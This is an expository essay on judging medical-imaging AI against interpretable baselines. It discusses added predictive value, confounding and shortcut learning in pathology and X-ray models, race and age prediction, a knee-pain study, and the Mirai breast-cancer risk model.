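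An invented example shows how different the two comparisons can be. Suppose 80% of ill people and 30% of healthy people report a symptom. The symptom alone has an AUC of 0.75. Now consider three models, each of which gives a yes-or-no answer:

| Model | AUC alone | AUC with the symptom | Added value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-derives the symptom exactly | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Detects something unrelated to the symptom in 60% of the ill and 40% of the healthy | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.04 |
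| Detects something unrelated to the symptom in 80% of the ill and 30% of the healthy | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

"Unrelated" means that, among the ill and among the healthy, people with and without the symptom are equally likely to get a yes. Anyone comparing the models' separate scores would prefer the one that re-derives the symptom to the one that scores 0.60, although only the 0.60 model adds information beyond the symptom. That model's figures are also close to those in the COVID-19 study, where a signal with an AUC of about 0.62 among people with similar symptoms raised the overall AUC from 0.757 to 0.787.

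The best possible combination of a model and the baseline performs at least as well as either alone, so a model whose AUC is 0.05 higher than the baseline's must add at least 0.05 to it. The residual, the difference between the two AUCs, is therefore a lower limit on what the model adds and can understate it.

To test whether a marker adds any predictive value, Vickers and colleagues recommend adding it to a regression that already contains the known predictors. The common alternative, testing whether two AUCs differ, misses real effects when researchers fit and compare the models on the same data. In one of their simulations, with 500 patients and a marker that did help, the regression test detected the effect about 90% of the time and the AUC test about 36%. Even a clearly significant result may reflect a gain too small to matter. *Beyond Molecular Classification*, a review of markers for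 cancer of the womb lining, adds that a baseline can go out of date. Older studies adjusted for stage and grade, which was reasonable then, but many hospitals now also classify these tumours by their molecular features, so a new marker has to improve on predictions that include those features too.

The practical value of 0.030 depends on the cost of mistakes. Coppock and colleagues measured it in infections prevented per test. In their simplest version, this is

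*p* × *se* × (*R* − *c*) − (1 − *p*) × (1 − *sp*) × *c*,

where *p* is the share of people infected, *se* and *sp* are the test's sensitivity and specificity, *R* is the number of people whom an infected person would otherwise infect, and *c* is the harm of isolating one person, expressed as a number of infections. Take the rule that isolates anyone with symptoms, with a sensitivity of 0.65 and a specificity of 0.80, and suppose that 2% of people are infected and *R* is 1. If *c* is 0.02, the rule prevents about nine infections per 1,000 tests. If *c* is 0.2, it does more harm than good, because it isolates so many healthy people. Across the conditions that the researchers tried, adding audio to the symptom model was sometimes better and sometimes worse than using symptoms alone.

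Symptoms and background facts also outperformed audio networks on another research group's data when each was scored separately. They had an AUC of 0.81, against 0.68 for the researchers' audio network and 0.66 for the other group's own. The test set had only 200 people, but the gap was large.

### The objection that matching removes real signal

COVID-19 causes coughs, so a network that detects a cough has detected an effect of the disease. If patients with and without COVID-19 are matched on cough, this ability no longer counts towards the network's measured accuracy. Epidemiologists call this problem over-matching. *The Search for Clinically Useful Biomarkers of Complex Disease* warns that matching on a mediator, a step on the path from cause to outcome, can make a valid marker look weaker than it is. *Methodologic considerations in the design and analysis of nested case-control studies*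 describes simulations in which matching biased results towards finding no effect. However, when the matching factor was linked to both the marker and the outcome, choosing the comparison group at random caused a larger bias in the other direction.

The 0.62 figure measures how well audio separates people who report the same symptoms, so the objection is correct that it isn't a fair measure of how well audio detects COVID-19. It is, however, the relevant measure for anyone who can ask about symptoms first. A network that has only learned to recognise coughs may genuinely detect the disease, but it adds nothing to asking people whether they have a cough.

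The objection also doesn't apply to the simulated general population, where the two groups weren't matched on symptoms. Infected people there were more than three times as likely to have symptoms, so the network got full credit for any cough it detected, but it still scored below the questionnaire.

Over-matching is a more serious concern when the named fact is missing, unreliable or expensive to obtain. Asking about a cough costs almost nothing, but a laboratory test can be expensive. A model that could infer the test result from an image the hospital already has might be useful even if it discovered nothing new, and matching on the test result would hide that benefit.

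### Tumour grade and gene changes

Models that predict gene changes from microscope slides raise both issues. Doctors use these changes to choose cancer drugs and normally find them through molecular tests. Inferring them from an ordinary stained slide would be faster and cheaper.

*Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (Dawood, Branson and colleagues, 2026) examined several kinds of such models for breast, bowel, lung and womb-lining cancer, using data from 8,221 patients. They included classifiers built on TITAN, a foundation model pretrained on 330,000 slides paired with pathology reports. The researchers identified which gene changes and tumour features tend to occur together, then measured each model's AUC within groups of patients who shared one of those features.

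For some predictions, tumour grade alone did nearly as well as a deep model. The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* reports accuracies of just over 80% for the deep models and around 75% for grade, though the study's metric was AUC. Kim Branson of the drug company GSK, one of the researchers, argues there that a model with no information beyond grade has only automated a shortcut.

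Nature Biomedical Engineering's *Peer Review File* contains more detailed figures in the researchers' replies to referees. TP53 is a gene that normally suppresses tumours, and the oestrogen receptor is a protein doctors test for to help decide whether to give hormone treatment.

| Prediction | AUC, all grades | AUC, within a grade |
|---|---|---|
| TP53 mutation, womb lining, same archive as training | 0.83 | 0.77 (high grade) |
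| TP53 mutation, womb lining, external archive | 0.61 | 0.53 (high grade) |
| TP53 mutation, breast | 0.84 | about 0.73 |
| Oestrogen receptor, breast, White patients only | 0.85 | 0.66 (grade 1) |

The rows for womb-lining cancer come from a model that predicts one gene change at a time. A model that predicted several at once did better on the external archive, but its AUC also fell within high-grade tumours, from 0.74 to 0.60. For breast cancer, the researchers trained a new model for each grade, so a smaller training set may explain some of the decline. Grade 1 breast cancers nearly always have the oestrogen receptor, which probably makes the last figure imprecise.

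These results show that grade contributed to the scores, but not that the models used only grade. An AUC of 0.73 among breast cancers of the same grade is well above chance. The 80% and 75% are also from separate scores, so a good combination of image and grade would gain at least those five points on the same cases, and possibly more. But the baseline includes only grade, so tumour subtype or site signatures might account for part of the gain. The breast slides came from The Cancer Genome Atlas, the archive in which Howard and colleagues found site signatures.

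In another experiment, a TP53 model had an AUC of 0.70 on high-grade womb-lining tumours from its own archive but only 0.36 on those from the external one. Dawood and colleagues attribute this to TP53 mutations being more common in high-grade tumours in the first archive but less common in them in the second. That can't be the whole explanation, because a model that used only grade would have an AUC of about 0.50 when every tumour had the same grade. Chance may have played a part, or the model may have used a visual feature whose link with the mutation reversed between the archives.

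### BRAF mutations and microsatellite instability

A bowel tumour has microsatellite instability (MSI) when a fault in DNA repair lets short repeated stretches of DNA change length. These tumours often look distinctive, with many immune cells, pools of mucus or solid sheets of cancer cells. They also often have mutations in the BRAF gene, so a model can predict BRAF mutations by recognising MSI.

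In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 bowel tumours have MSI, and BRAF is mutated in 100 of those and in 40 of the other 800. A model that detects MSI perfectly, and nothing else, labels all 200 as BRAF-mutated. Its sensitivity is 100/140, or 0.71, and its specificity is 760/860, or 0.88, so its AUC is 0.80. But its AUC is 0.50 among tumours with MSI and also among those without it. Half of the tumours it flags have no BRAF mutation, and it misses all 40 mutations in tumours without MSI.

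A model that confuses MSI with a BRAF mutation could have a good AUC and still lead doctors to choose the wrong drug. MSI predicts a response to immunotherapy drugs such as pembrolizumab, while doctors treat the most common BRAF mutation with drugs that block BRAF's signalling.

Real models show much the same pattern. Gustav, van Treeck and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing genotype–phenotype correlations in colorectal cancer with deep learning*, trained a network to predict many gene changes at once and tested it on patients from two other studies. Its AUC was 0.93 for MSI and 0.78 for BRAF mutations. Among tumours without MSI, its AUCs for the main gene changes were mostly between 0.60 and 0.70. Only 39 of those tumours had a BRAF mutation, so the BRAF estimate is uncertain. Leaving MSI out of the training labels barely changed the BRAF results, as one would expect if the network could learn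 what MSI looks like from the BRAF labels.

The small remaining signal may be real. A pathologist's review of the image patches that the network relied on most pointed to tumour budding (small clusters of cancer cells breaking away at the tumour's edge) as a possible sign of BRAF mutations in tumours without MSI. Pathologists already have a name for budding, so the baseline might eventually include it too.

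Gustav and colleagues disagree with calling the appearance of MSI a confounder. They regard it as a shared phenotype, a set of visible features that reflects several linked gene changes. This is a reasonable description of the biology, and it raises the over-matching objection again, because separating tumours by MSI removes a pattern that does accompany BRAF mutations. But a doctor who already has the MSI result needs to know what the slide adds to it.

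A slide model could help a hospital that has not yet tested for MSI decide which patients to test first. Dawood and colleagues accept this use as long as a molecular test confirms the result. One of their referees asked why an oncologist would accept a 90% accurate prediction when a standard stain can detect the oestrogen receptor directly. There is little reason to do so for that receptor, except where tissue or money is short.

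The case is stronger for slower or scarcer tests. *The role of artificial intelligence-based foundation models and “copilots” in cancer pathology* describes a model that predicts mutations in EGFR, a gene that doctors test when choosing drugs for lung cancer. When researchers ran the model on new patients without using its predictions in their care, it had an AUC of 0.890. They estimated that it could reduce the number of rapid molecular tests by up to 43% while maintaining the usual diagnostic standard.

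## Predictive signals that people cannot see

Networks pick up patterns in medical scans that people do not notice even when they look for them. Such a pattern may be an early sign of disease that nobody has described or a trace of the scanner, and people's inability to see it does not favour either explanation.

### Learning from labels that look wrong

The clearest evidence that invisible patterns can predict well comes from photographs. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people notice no difference, yet a network changes its answer. In the best-known case, a network that had recognised a panda called the altered picture a gibbon, with 99.3% confidence. Most researchers regarded these pictures, known as adversarial examples, as a malfunction. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that the alterations work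 because they change real patterns that people can't perceive but that help to predict what the picture shows.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* defines a feature as any rule *f* that turns a picture *x* into a number, scaled to average zero over all the pictures. With two classes labeled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if the average of *y* × *f*(*x*) is above zero, which means that *f*(*x*) tends to be higher for the first class. The feature is robust if that average stays above zero even after someone changes every picture, within a small allowed limit, to lower the average as much as possible. A useful feature that is not robust is called non-robust. It helps predict the label on ordinary pictures, but changes too small for people to notice can cancel or reverse its relationship with the label.

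A pattern can be both faint and informative. Suppose each of a picture's 10,000 pixels is on average 0.2 brightness levels (out of 256) above some midpoint in pictures of dogs and 0.2 below it in pictures of cats, and that each pixel also varies independently with a standard deviation of 10 levels. A single pixel is almost useless for telling the two apart. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.1 levels, so a rule that checks whether the average is above the midpoint is right about 98% of the time. Darkening every pixel of a dog picture by 0.4 levels, which nobody would notice, makes the rule wrong about 98% of the time. Scanner noise can identify a machine in the same way.

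Ilyas and colleagues tested their idea in four steps:

1. They trained an ordinary network on correctly labelled pictures.
2. They took each training picture, say of a dog, chose a new class for it, say cat, and altered the picture imperceptibly so that the network would classify it as a cat.
3. They labelled the altered picture "cat", although people still see a dog.
4. They trained a new network on these altered pictures alone, then tested it on normal pictures with correct labels.

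They chose the new classes either at random or by a fixed swap (every dog becomes a cat, for example). The table gives the share of normal test pictures that the networks classified correctly. The first collection, CIFAR-10, has ten classes, so guessing would give 10%.

| Labels in training | CIFAR-10 | Part of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random new class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
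| Fixed swap | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed swap is the most convincing test. A network that learned from these labels what dogs visibly look like would call every real dog a cat, and would do worse than guessing. The new network got 43.7% right, so it must have learned from the alterations. (With random classes, a little visible information could leak into the alterations and help the network, but with the fixed swap any visible information counts against it.)

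In a published commentary on the experiment, Eric Wallace objected that the first network had learned from correct labels and that the alterations transferred what it had learned to the second. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this description but replied that the alterations could transfer only knowledge of non-robust features, which was their point.

They also found evidence that different networks learn similar invisible patterns. They trained five network designs on the fixed-swap pictures, and the designs that learned most from those pictures were also fooled most often by alterations made for the original network.

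The experiment shows that patterns people cannot see can carry a lot of information about the label. However, the test pictures came from the same collections as the training pictures, so this was an internal test. A feature counts as useful if it correlates with the label in the data at hand, so an imperceptible trace of which hospital an image came from would count whenever one hospital had more sick patients. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) allows for this by distinguishing non-robust features that accompany meaningful patterns, such as shapes, from those that are artefacts of the data set. Some adversarial examples may not involve predictive patterns at all, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes some as blind spots in one particular set of weights.

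### Buckner: useful patterns can be artefacts

In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) accepts that the patterns predict, but argues that researchers were wrong to assume a pattern must be either noise, which predicts nothing new, or signal, which belongs to the thing under study. He argues that a pattern can also be an artefact, which arises from an interaction between the world and the instrument or method that processes the data. An artefact can predict well without being a property of the thing under study.

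Lens flare is a simple example. The streaks in a photograph show where the light source was and how bright it was, but they were not in the scene, and their shape depends on the lens. Buckner also describes cycling through a German forest where sunlight flickering between the trees reliably set off a migraine aura, a jagged shimmer across the field of vision. Buckner had no other visual migraines in Germany, so the aura perfectly predicted being in that forest on a sunny day, even though it was not a feature of the forest.

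A third case comes from signal processing, where engineers often approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves. Where the signal jumps suddenly, the sum overshoots by about 9% of the height of the jump, and adding more waves makes the overshoot narrower but no lower. Engineers can use the overshoot to locate the jump accurately, but it gives the wrong height for the signal.

Buckner thinks researchers have to decide case by case whether a pattern that people can't perceive is an artefact, because the answer depends partly on what the investigator wants to know. People can miss real patterns. Many birds have four kinds of colour receptor where most people have three, so plumage that looks dull to a person may look striking to another bird, and a biologist who ignored the extra colours could misunderstand the bird's courtship. Networks might likewise detect real patterns in domains such as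 protein folding, where human intuition is poor.

He suggests three ways to do this. Researchers can trace where a pattern comes from, as they did when they traced the checkerboard textures in early computer-generated pictures to a particular step in the software. They can check whether very different methods find the same pattern. They can also intervene and see what changes. Migraine medicine would stop the aura but leave the forest unchanged. But if altering a pattern in a protein reliably changed how the protein folds, the pattern would be more than an artefact.

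Agreement between methods is weaker evidence in medical imaging than it sounds, because networks trained on the same scans may all learn the same scanner noise. Agreement can rule out a quirk of one network, but not a flaw in how the dataset was assembled.

Ilyas and colleagues therefore show that patterns people cannot see can be useful, but Buckner shows that a useful pattern is not necessarily a discovery. Buckner's argument does not establish how many of the patterns are artefacts. The line between visible and invisible patterns is also not fixed. In one experiment that Buckner describes, people did much better than chance at choosing the label a computer would give to pictures built to fool networks. People have also learned to see some retinal signs after networks detected them.

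### Sex, age and heart failure

Medical images contain a good deal of information about patients that doctors don't normally read from them. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, trained networks to recognise personal attributes from the chest X-rays of 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure at a large hospital, and from two public collections, MIMIC-CXR and Stanford's CheXpert. These are the AUCs:

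| Attribute | Respiratory failure patients | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Older than about 60 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Obese | 0.91 | – | – |
| Has a pacemaker | 0.97 | – | – |
| Black | 0.66 | – | – |
| Insured through Medicaid | – | 0.70 | – |
| Married | – | 0.65 | – |

Some of these are easy to explain, because a pacemaker and body fat are visible on an X-ray. Doctors find sex harder to judge, and heat maps suggested that the network used breast tissue and the shoulder blades to predict it.

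The network probably predicted insurance by estimating the patient's age from the bones. Insurance itself does not alter the chest, and age alone predicted insurance with an AUC of 0.70, the same as the network's. An image model can therefore appear to detect something that is not in the image when it is detecting something correlated with it.

Jabbour and colleagues then tested whether a diagnostic network would exploit such attributes. They built a training set in which heart failure and being older than 63 always went together, and a test set of 111 patients in which the two were unrelated. A network trained in the usual way diagnosed heart failure in the test patients with an AUC of 0.66.

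Their remedy raised the score to 0.84. They first trained the network on the public collections and on pneumonia in the respiratory failure patients, where the diagnosis was not tied to age. They then froze every layer except the last and trained that layer on the skewed heart failure data, so the network could reweight the features it had learned for pneumonia but could not learn new ones for age. The scores are imprecise (the 95% confidence intervals are 0.54 to 0.77 before the remedy and 0.73 to 0.92 after), but the retrained network's output also followed patients' ages less closely.

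Unlike adjustments to the early COVID-19 collections, this remedy could work even though the unwanted cue was perfectly linked to one diagnosis, because it added a second diagnosis, pneumonia, that was not linked to the cue. Much of the benefit disappeared when pneumonia was also strongly linked to the cue.

A cue seems to do more harm when a network can detect it more easily. Jabbour and colleagues blurred X-rays with one of two filters and, in the training data, matched the filter to the diagnosis. When a network could tell the filters apart with an AUC of 0.98 or 0.85, diagnosis became significantly worse on test data where the filter was not linked to the diagnosis. At an AUC of 0.73, there was no significant loss.

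### Self-reported race

Race is more puzzling. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) treat it as a social category, recorded as patients reported it, and note that genetic variation is greater within races than between them. Radiologists generally believe they can't tell a patient's race from a scan. Gichoya and colleagues did not test this belief, but *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that a chest X-ray model encoded significantly more demographic information, including race, than radiologists could detect.

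Networks trained by Gichoya and colleagues recognised Black patients on chest X-rays with AUCs of 0.94 to 0.99 in internal tests and 0.96 to 0.98 on other datasets. Their AUCs were lower on mammograms (0.81) and on chest CT scans from new sources (0.87 and 0.90).

The obvious explanations accounted for little of the models' ability to predict race from X-rays. Body mass index predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and the recorded diagnoses with at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and build together reached 0.65. Clipping the brightest parts of the X-rays to hide differences in bone density left the AUC at about 0.95. However, a network trained on data with diseases equally distributed reached only 0.75. Balancing data usually means discarding images, which may explain some of the drop, but disease could have played a larger part than the other tests suggest.

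The researchers next degraded the X-rays to find out where the information was. A low-pass filter blurs the picture, keeping broad shapes and removing fine detail, while a high-pass filter keeps edges and texture. Networks trained on low-pass images did well until the filter had removed nearly all the detail. Networks trained on high-pass images did well even when the radiologists on the team could not tell that the pictures were X-rays.

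Lowering the resolution to 160 by 160 pixels left the AUC above 0.95, and even at 4 by 4 pixels the network predicted race better than chance. Adding noise reduced the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80. In most cases, the network did almost as well with one-ninth of the X-ray as with the whole. Covering up a single spot would evidently not hide a patient's race. But the tests don't identify the cause, because anatomy and image processing can both leave traces throughout an X-ray.

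Jabbour and colleagues found a much lower AUC of 0.66, possibly because their study was small. Only 9% of their 1,296 patients were Black, and the confidence interval runs from 0.54 to 0.79. Gichoya and colleagues suggest that the earlier network's pretraining may also have lowered its score.

Gichoya and colleagues thought local differences in how hospitals take X-rays were unlikely to explain the networks' ability to predict race, since the networks worked at new hospitals and also when all the training images came from one machine or one hospital. But hospitals can share habits, such as using portable machines for their sickest patients. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (Lotter, 2024) found that technical settings for taking and processing the X-rays influenced networks' predictions of race, partly because those settings differed between racial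 groups in the original data. This explains only part of the networks' ability to predict race. Adjusting for the differences in settings, without using any information about race, also reduced a known tendency of diagnostic models to miss disease in underserved groups.

*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks could estimate age and sex from heart ultrasound videos, including those from another institution. Predictions of race were less accurate and did not transfer well. They seemed to depend on known confounders that differ between racial groups. This suggests that networks may predict race from a different mixture of cues in each kind of scan, though it does not overturn the X-ray results.

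Networks can predict a patient's race from chest X-rays very accurately, even at new hospitals, although radiologists can't see it in the images. Patients can report their race themselves, so the prediction isn't new knowledge, even though it has the properties people might expect of an insight beyond human reach. If a network uses race to predict a disease, an interpretable baseline that includes self-reported race might recover some of the network's advantage.

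### Beer, beans and knee X-rays

In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) chose targets that an X-ray should not reveal. They trained standard networks on knee X-rays to predict which patients avoided beer and which avoided refried beans. The AUCs were 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans.

Hill and colleagues linked the predictions of bean consumption to confounding variables that networks can detect in knee X-rays, not to any effect of beans on the knee. They found that preprocessing the X-rays was not enough to remove these variables. Diet varies with where people live, their sex and their background, and so do the clinics they attend and the machines those clinics use.

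Researchers have offered similar scores as evidence of real biology, such as those for gene changes in bowel tumours without microsatellite instability. The tumour results may still be right, since a mutation could plausibly alter how tissue looks. But an AUC in this range is weak evidence that the image contains a direct trace of the target, so most of the support for that claim has to come from other evidence.

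### Information a model contains and information it uses

Information can contribute to a model's advantage over a baseline only if the model uses it. Many studies show only that information is decodable, meaning that a second classifier can learn to extract it from the first model's internal features.

Suppose a network reduces each X-ray to two numbers, lung cloudiness and bone density, and its pneumonia score is the cloudiness alone. A second classifier could estimate a patient's age from the bone density. But changing the bone density would not change the pneumonia score, so the network contains information about age without using it. If the pneumonia score were instead the cloudiness minus half the bone density, the age classifier would work equally well, but the network would be using that information.

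*Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) examined a network trained to tell which part of a fetus an ultrasound image showed, such as the head or the thigh bone. A second classifier could identify the scanner from the network's features with an AUC of 0.914. But the weights the network used to identify the body part had almost nothing in common with the weights for identifying the scanner, so the network probably made little use of information about the scanner.

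The researchers then trained a network on data in which most images of each body part came from one scanner. For example, 700 head images came from one scanner and 150 from each of the other two. This time the two sets of weights became more alike. The network's accuracy hardly changed, so an ordinary test score would not have revealed the difference. The photoacoustic networks trained on balanced data also contained information that they hardly used.

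The race results mostly concern whether networks can predict race from the images. Gichoya and colleagues trained networks to do this, and their success proves that the images contain information about race. Their preprint, *Reading Race* (2021), also includes race classifiers built from networks first trained for other tasks, such as detecting disease. Those experiments can show whether a diagnostic network retains information about race, but not whether its diagnoses depend on it.

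Gichoya and colleagues nevertheless write that models appear to use race to produce different health outcomes for different groups. They infer this from their own results and earlier reports that diagnostic models are less accurate for some groups. MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* provides some further evidence, describing 2024 research in which the models that best predicted demographics also had the largest gaps in diagnostic accuracy between groups. But such gaps can have other causes, including the technical settings that Lotter studied. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) acknowledges that it is hard to tell whether a model exploits a potential racial shortcut.

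The heart failure experiment is stronger evidence that networks use age, because Jabbour and colleagues changed the link between age and disease in the training data, and the diagnoses changed with it. It shows that networks will use age when it helps them fit the training data, but not how often they do so with ordinary data, where the link is much weaker. Finding out what a particular model uses generally requires changing something in the image or the model and measuring the effect on its predictions.

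### Fine detail in mammograms

In *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) used low-pass filters to remove fine detail from mammograms and compared the effect on networks and on radiologists looking for breast cancer.

The researchers analysed two kinds of finding separately. For microcalcifications (tiny specks of calcium), they could not establish whether networks and radiologists used different features. For soft tissue lesions, such as lumps, the networks relied on fine detail that the radiologists ignored. Much of what mattered to the networks was outside the areas the radiologists found most suspicious. This difference did not appear when the researchers analysed both kinds together.

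This is better evidence than a decoding study, because removing the fine detail affected the networks' predictions. The networks were using something in the mammograms that radiologists were not. It might be an unnamed texture that accompanies cancer in the surrounding breast tissue. But detectors and image-processing software also leave many of their traces in fine detail, and the filter would remove either one.

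## Extra predictive power that held up

For a few models, researchers have ruled out more alternative explanations than the experiment with filtered mammograms could, and much of the extra predictive power remained. They can explain more of it for some models than for others.

### Knee pain that the standard grade misses

Doctors usually rate knee arthritis with the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, a score from 0 to 4 based on what a radiologist sees on an X-ray. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than white patients with the same grade. The extra pain might come from outside the knee, for example from stress. Or the grade, which doctors developed decades ago in white British populations, might miss something inside the knee. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* (Grote and Keeling, 2022) describes how Pierson and colleagues tried to decide between these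 explanations in 2021.

Pierson and colleagues used X-rays of 4,172 people who had knee arthritis or a high risk of it. They had also filled in a pain questionnaire, scored from 0 (worst pain) to 100 (no pain). The researchers trained a network on 2,877 of these people to predict the pain score of each knee, and tested it on the other 1,295. The choice of label was important because a network trained on radiologists' grades would have learned to reproduce those grades, including their omissions.

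The researchers then fitted a regression that predicted pain from a patient's race and one measure of severity. The coefficient on race is the gap in pain between Black patients and others whose knees look equally bad by that measure.

| Severity measure | Remaining racial gap in pain | Share of the gap explained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 points | – |
| Standard grade | 9.7 points | 9% |
| Network's prediction | 6.1 points | 43% |

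The 95% confidence intervals for the two shares (3–16% and 33–56%) are far apart. The network also explained more than the grade did of the pain gap between richer and poorer patients (32% versus 16%) and between those with and without a college degree (30% versus 8%). Neither measure predicts an individual's pain well. The network's output accounted for 16% of the variation in pain scores, and the grade for 10%.

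### Checks for confounding in the knee study

The beer and bean predictions came from the same collection of knee X-rays, as Dartmouth Health reports. Pierson and colleagues therefore needed to show that their network was not using the same sort of cue. One set of checks asked whether its predictions still tracked pain after adjusting for other facts:

| Also adjusting for | Difference in reported pain per point of predicted pain |
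|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.94 |
| Race, income and education | 0.83 |
| Recruitment site, visit, age, sex, body mass index, past injury and other background facts | 0.77 |
| The standard grade and 18 other features that radiologists look for | 0.95 |

The researchers also trained the network on four of the study's five recruitment sites and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each site. On average, the network explained 31% of the racial gap at the new site, compared with 7% for the grade. This was a fairly easy external test because all five sites belonged to one study.

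Adjusting for race does not rule out that the network was partly detecting race, as networks can on chest X-rays. Suppose arthritis is equally severe in two groups, but one group reports 10 points more pain because of stress. A network that detects severity and, less reliably, group membership might predict 5 points more pain for that group on average. Adjusting for its predictions would cut the gap from 10 points to about 5, even though nothing in the knees explains the gap. The predictions would still track pain within each group because the network also detects severity.

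Pierson and colleagues also trained a network on data with no Black patients, so it could not have learned that Black patients report more pain. It still explained about a fifth of the racial gap in pain, 2.3 times as much as the standard grade did. Networks trained on equally large but diverse samples explained 4.9 times as much as the grade, on average. The researchers conclude that diverse data made the network better at measuring severity, but detecting race would produce the same difference. So the explanation of about a fifth of the gap probably doesn't depend on detecting race, but the rest of the 43% might.

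Results over time also favour a cause inside the knee. Among patients with the same pain at the start, those predicted to have worse pain were more likely to be in severe pain later. The model's output also weakly predicted which knees would later get a worse grade, which is hard to explain by stress alone.

### Whether the knee signal has a name

Nobody has identified what the knee network detects. Heat maps pointed to the joint space and the area around it, which is where a radiologist would look anyway. Grote and Keeling note that Pierson and colleagues assume the cause lies in the knee without giving a causal explanation. Ludwig and Mullainathan, in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, go further and write that knees have physical defects medicine does not yet understand, though they grant that the study could not isolate them. (Mullainathan was also one of the knee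 study's authors.)

That may be right, but the baseline was not complete enough to establish it. The 18 extra features included bone spurs, cysts and narrowing of the joint. Radiologists had not recorded most of these features for people who never developed arthritis by the standard grade, and Pierson and colleagues set the missing values to zero. Yet painful knees with low grades are the ones whose pain the grade fails to explain. *Deep Learning Analysis of Routine Preoperative Knee Radiographs for Five-Year Prediction* (2026) lists leg alignment and the bone around the joint among the things that the grade reduces to one number. The 18 features did not include alignment, even though it is a named feature.

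Radiologists also disagree about the grade. *Cross‐Institutional Five‐Class Kellgren–Lawrence Grading of Knee Osteoarthritis via Multitask Deep Learning* (2026) reports reliability between readers of 0.56 to 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement. A network that measured the joint space more consistently than people do could beat their grades without detecting anything new. MRI scans give some evidence against this simple explanation. For about a fifth of the observations, a radiologist had scored an MRI scan for damage to cartilage, bone and meniscus. Those scores explained 2% of the racial gap, while the network's X-ray predictions explained 52%. But Pierson and colleagues had reduced the MRI scores to ten yes-or-no variables, which may have discarded useful detail.

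The signal could matter for treatment, because patients with higher grades are more likely to get a knee replacement. If surgeons used the network's score in place of the grade, the share of Black patients' knees potentially eligible for surgery would rise from 11% to 22%. Whether the additional operations would relieve pain is unknown.

### Mirai and the difference between two breasts

Mirai is a deep model that takes the four images of a standard mammogram and estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer over each of the next five years. Its developers tested it in five countries and found concordance indices of 0.69 to 0.78. (The concordance index is similar to the AUC but also accounts for when each cancer appeared.) They did not know which image features were responsible for this performance.

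In 2024 a Duke University team that included Rudin found part of the answer while trying to run Mirai on collections that showed only one breast. The team mirrored each image to stand in for the other side, and Mirai gave every woman a low risk. It did the same when they mirrored images from complete mammograms, even if the original showed a lesion that needed attention. Mirai evidently depended on differences between the left and right breasts.

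The team built a simpler model, AsymMirai, that uses only those differences:

1. Mirai's own image layers convert each of the four images into a grid of features.
2. AsymMirai compares the left and right grids at matching places.
3. It finds the area where they differ most, once for the view from above and once for the view from the side.
4. It averages the two differences to get a single risk score.

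The study used 210,067 screening mammograms from 81,824 patients at Emory University. The AUCs below come from a subset that the researchers kept out of AsymMirai's training. This subset had 41,988 mammograms for the one-year forecast and fewer for the longer forecasts, which need more follow-up.

| Years ahead | Mirai | AsymMirai |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
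| 4 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

AsymMirai kept between 76% and 85% of Mirai's advantage over guessing. The remaining difference is small but unlikely to be due to chance. The two models' scores for individual women also differ more than one would expect from the AUCs. The correlation between the scores was about 0.70, so they share only about half their variation, and Mirai must be using something besides local asymmetry.

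The word "asymmetry" only partly describes the signal. Radiologists already look for asymmetry, and other researchers had built risk models from hand-designed measures of it a decade earlier. But AsymMirai compares features that Mirai learned, most of which have no names. A doctor can see from its output where two breasts differ but not what kind of difference it measured, so it is not an interpretable baseline in the strict sense.

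Knowing the location is still useful, because it let the Duke team see that some false alarms came from a badly positioned breast, harmless calcium deposits, or an implant that staff had left out of one image. The team also reports a three-year AUC of 0.92 among women for whom AsymMirai highlighted the same spot in successive mammograms, but this is weak evidence because only five women in the group developed cancer.

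### What Mirai detects, and where it does worse

Mirai might predict cancer by recognising breasts that are prone to it, or by detecting small tumours that are already there. Santeramo, Damiani and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Are better AI algorithms for breast cancer detection also better at predicting*, using mammograms from the English screening programme. They selected 1,693 women whose cancer the programme had detected three years after a mammogram on which radiologists found nothing. They matched each woman with one of the same age who did not have cancer and had been screened at the same site on the same type of machine.

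On the earlier mammograms, Mirai's AUC was 0.67. Site, machine and age can't explain this result, because the pairs shared all three. On the later mammograms, where the cancer was detectable, Mirai's AUC was 0.89.

The earlier score also depended on the tumour's size at detection. It was 0.64 for cancers under 10 millimetres and 0.74 for those of 30 millimetres or more, which were more likely to have been present three years before. Three other networks, designed only to detect existing cancers, could also forecast future ones to some extent, with AUCs of 0.59 to 0.63. Santeramo and colleagues conclude that Mirai is finding early signs of cancer. They did not check whether it was responding to the place where the tumour later appeared, so they allow that it may instead be detecting a general change across the breast that accompanies cancer.

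If they are right, the signal is genuine, and much of it may be a faint version of a lump that radiologists would recognise at a later stage. Detecting that lump three years early could still be very valuable.

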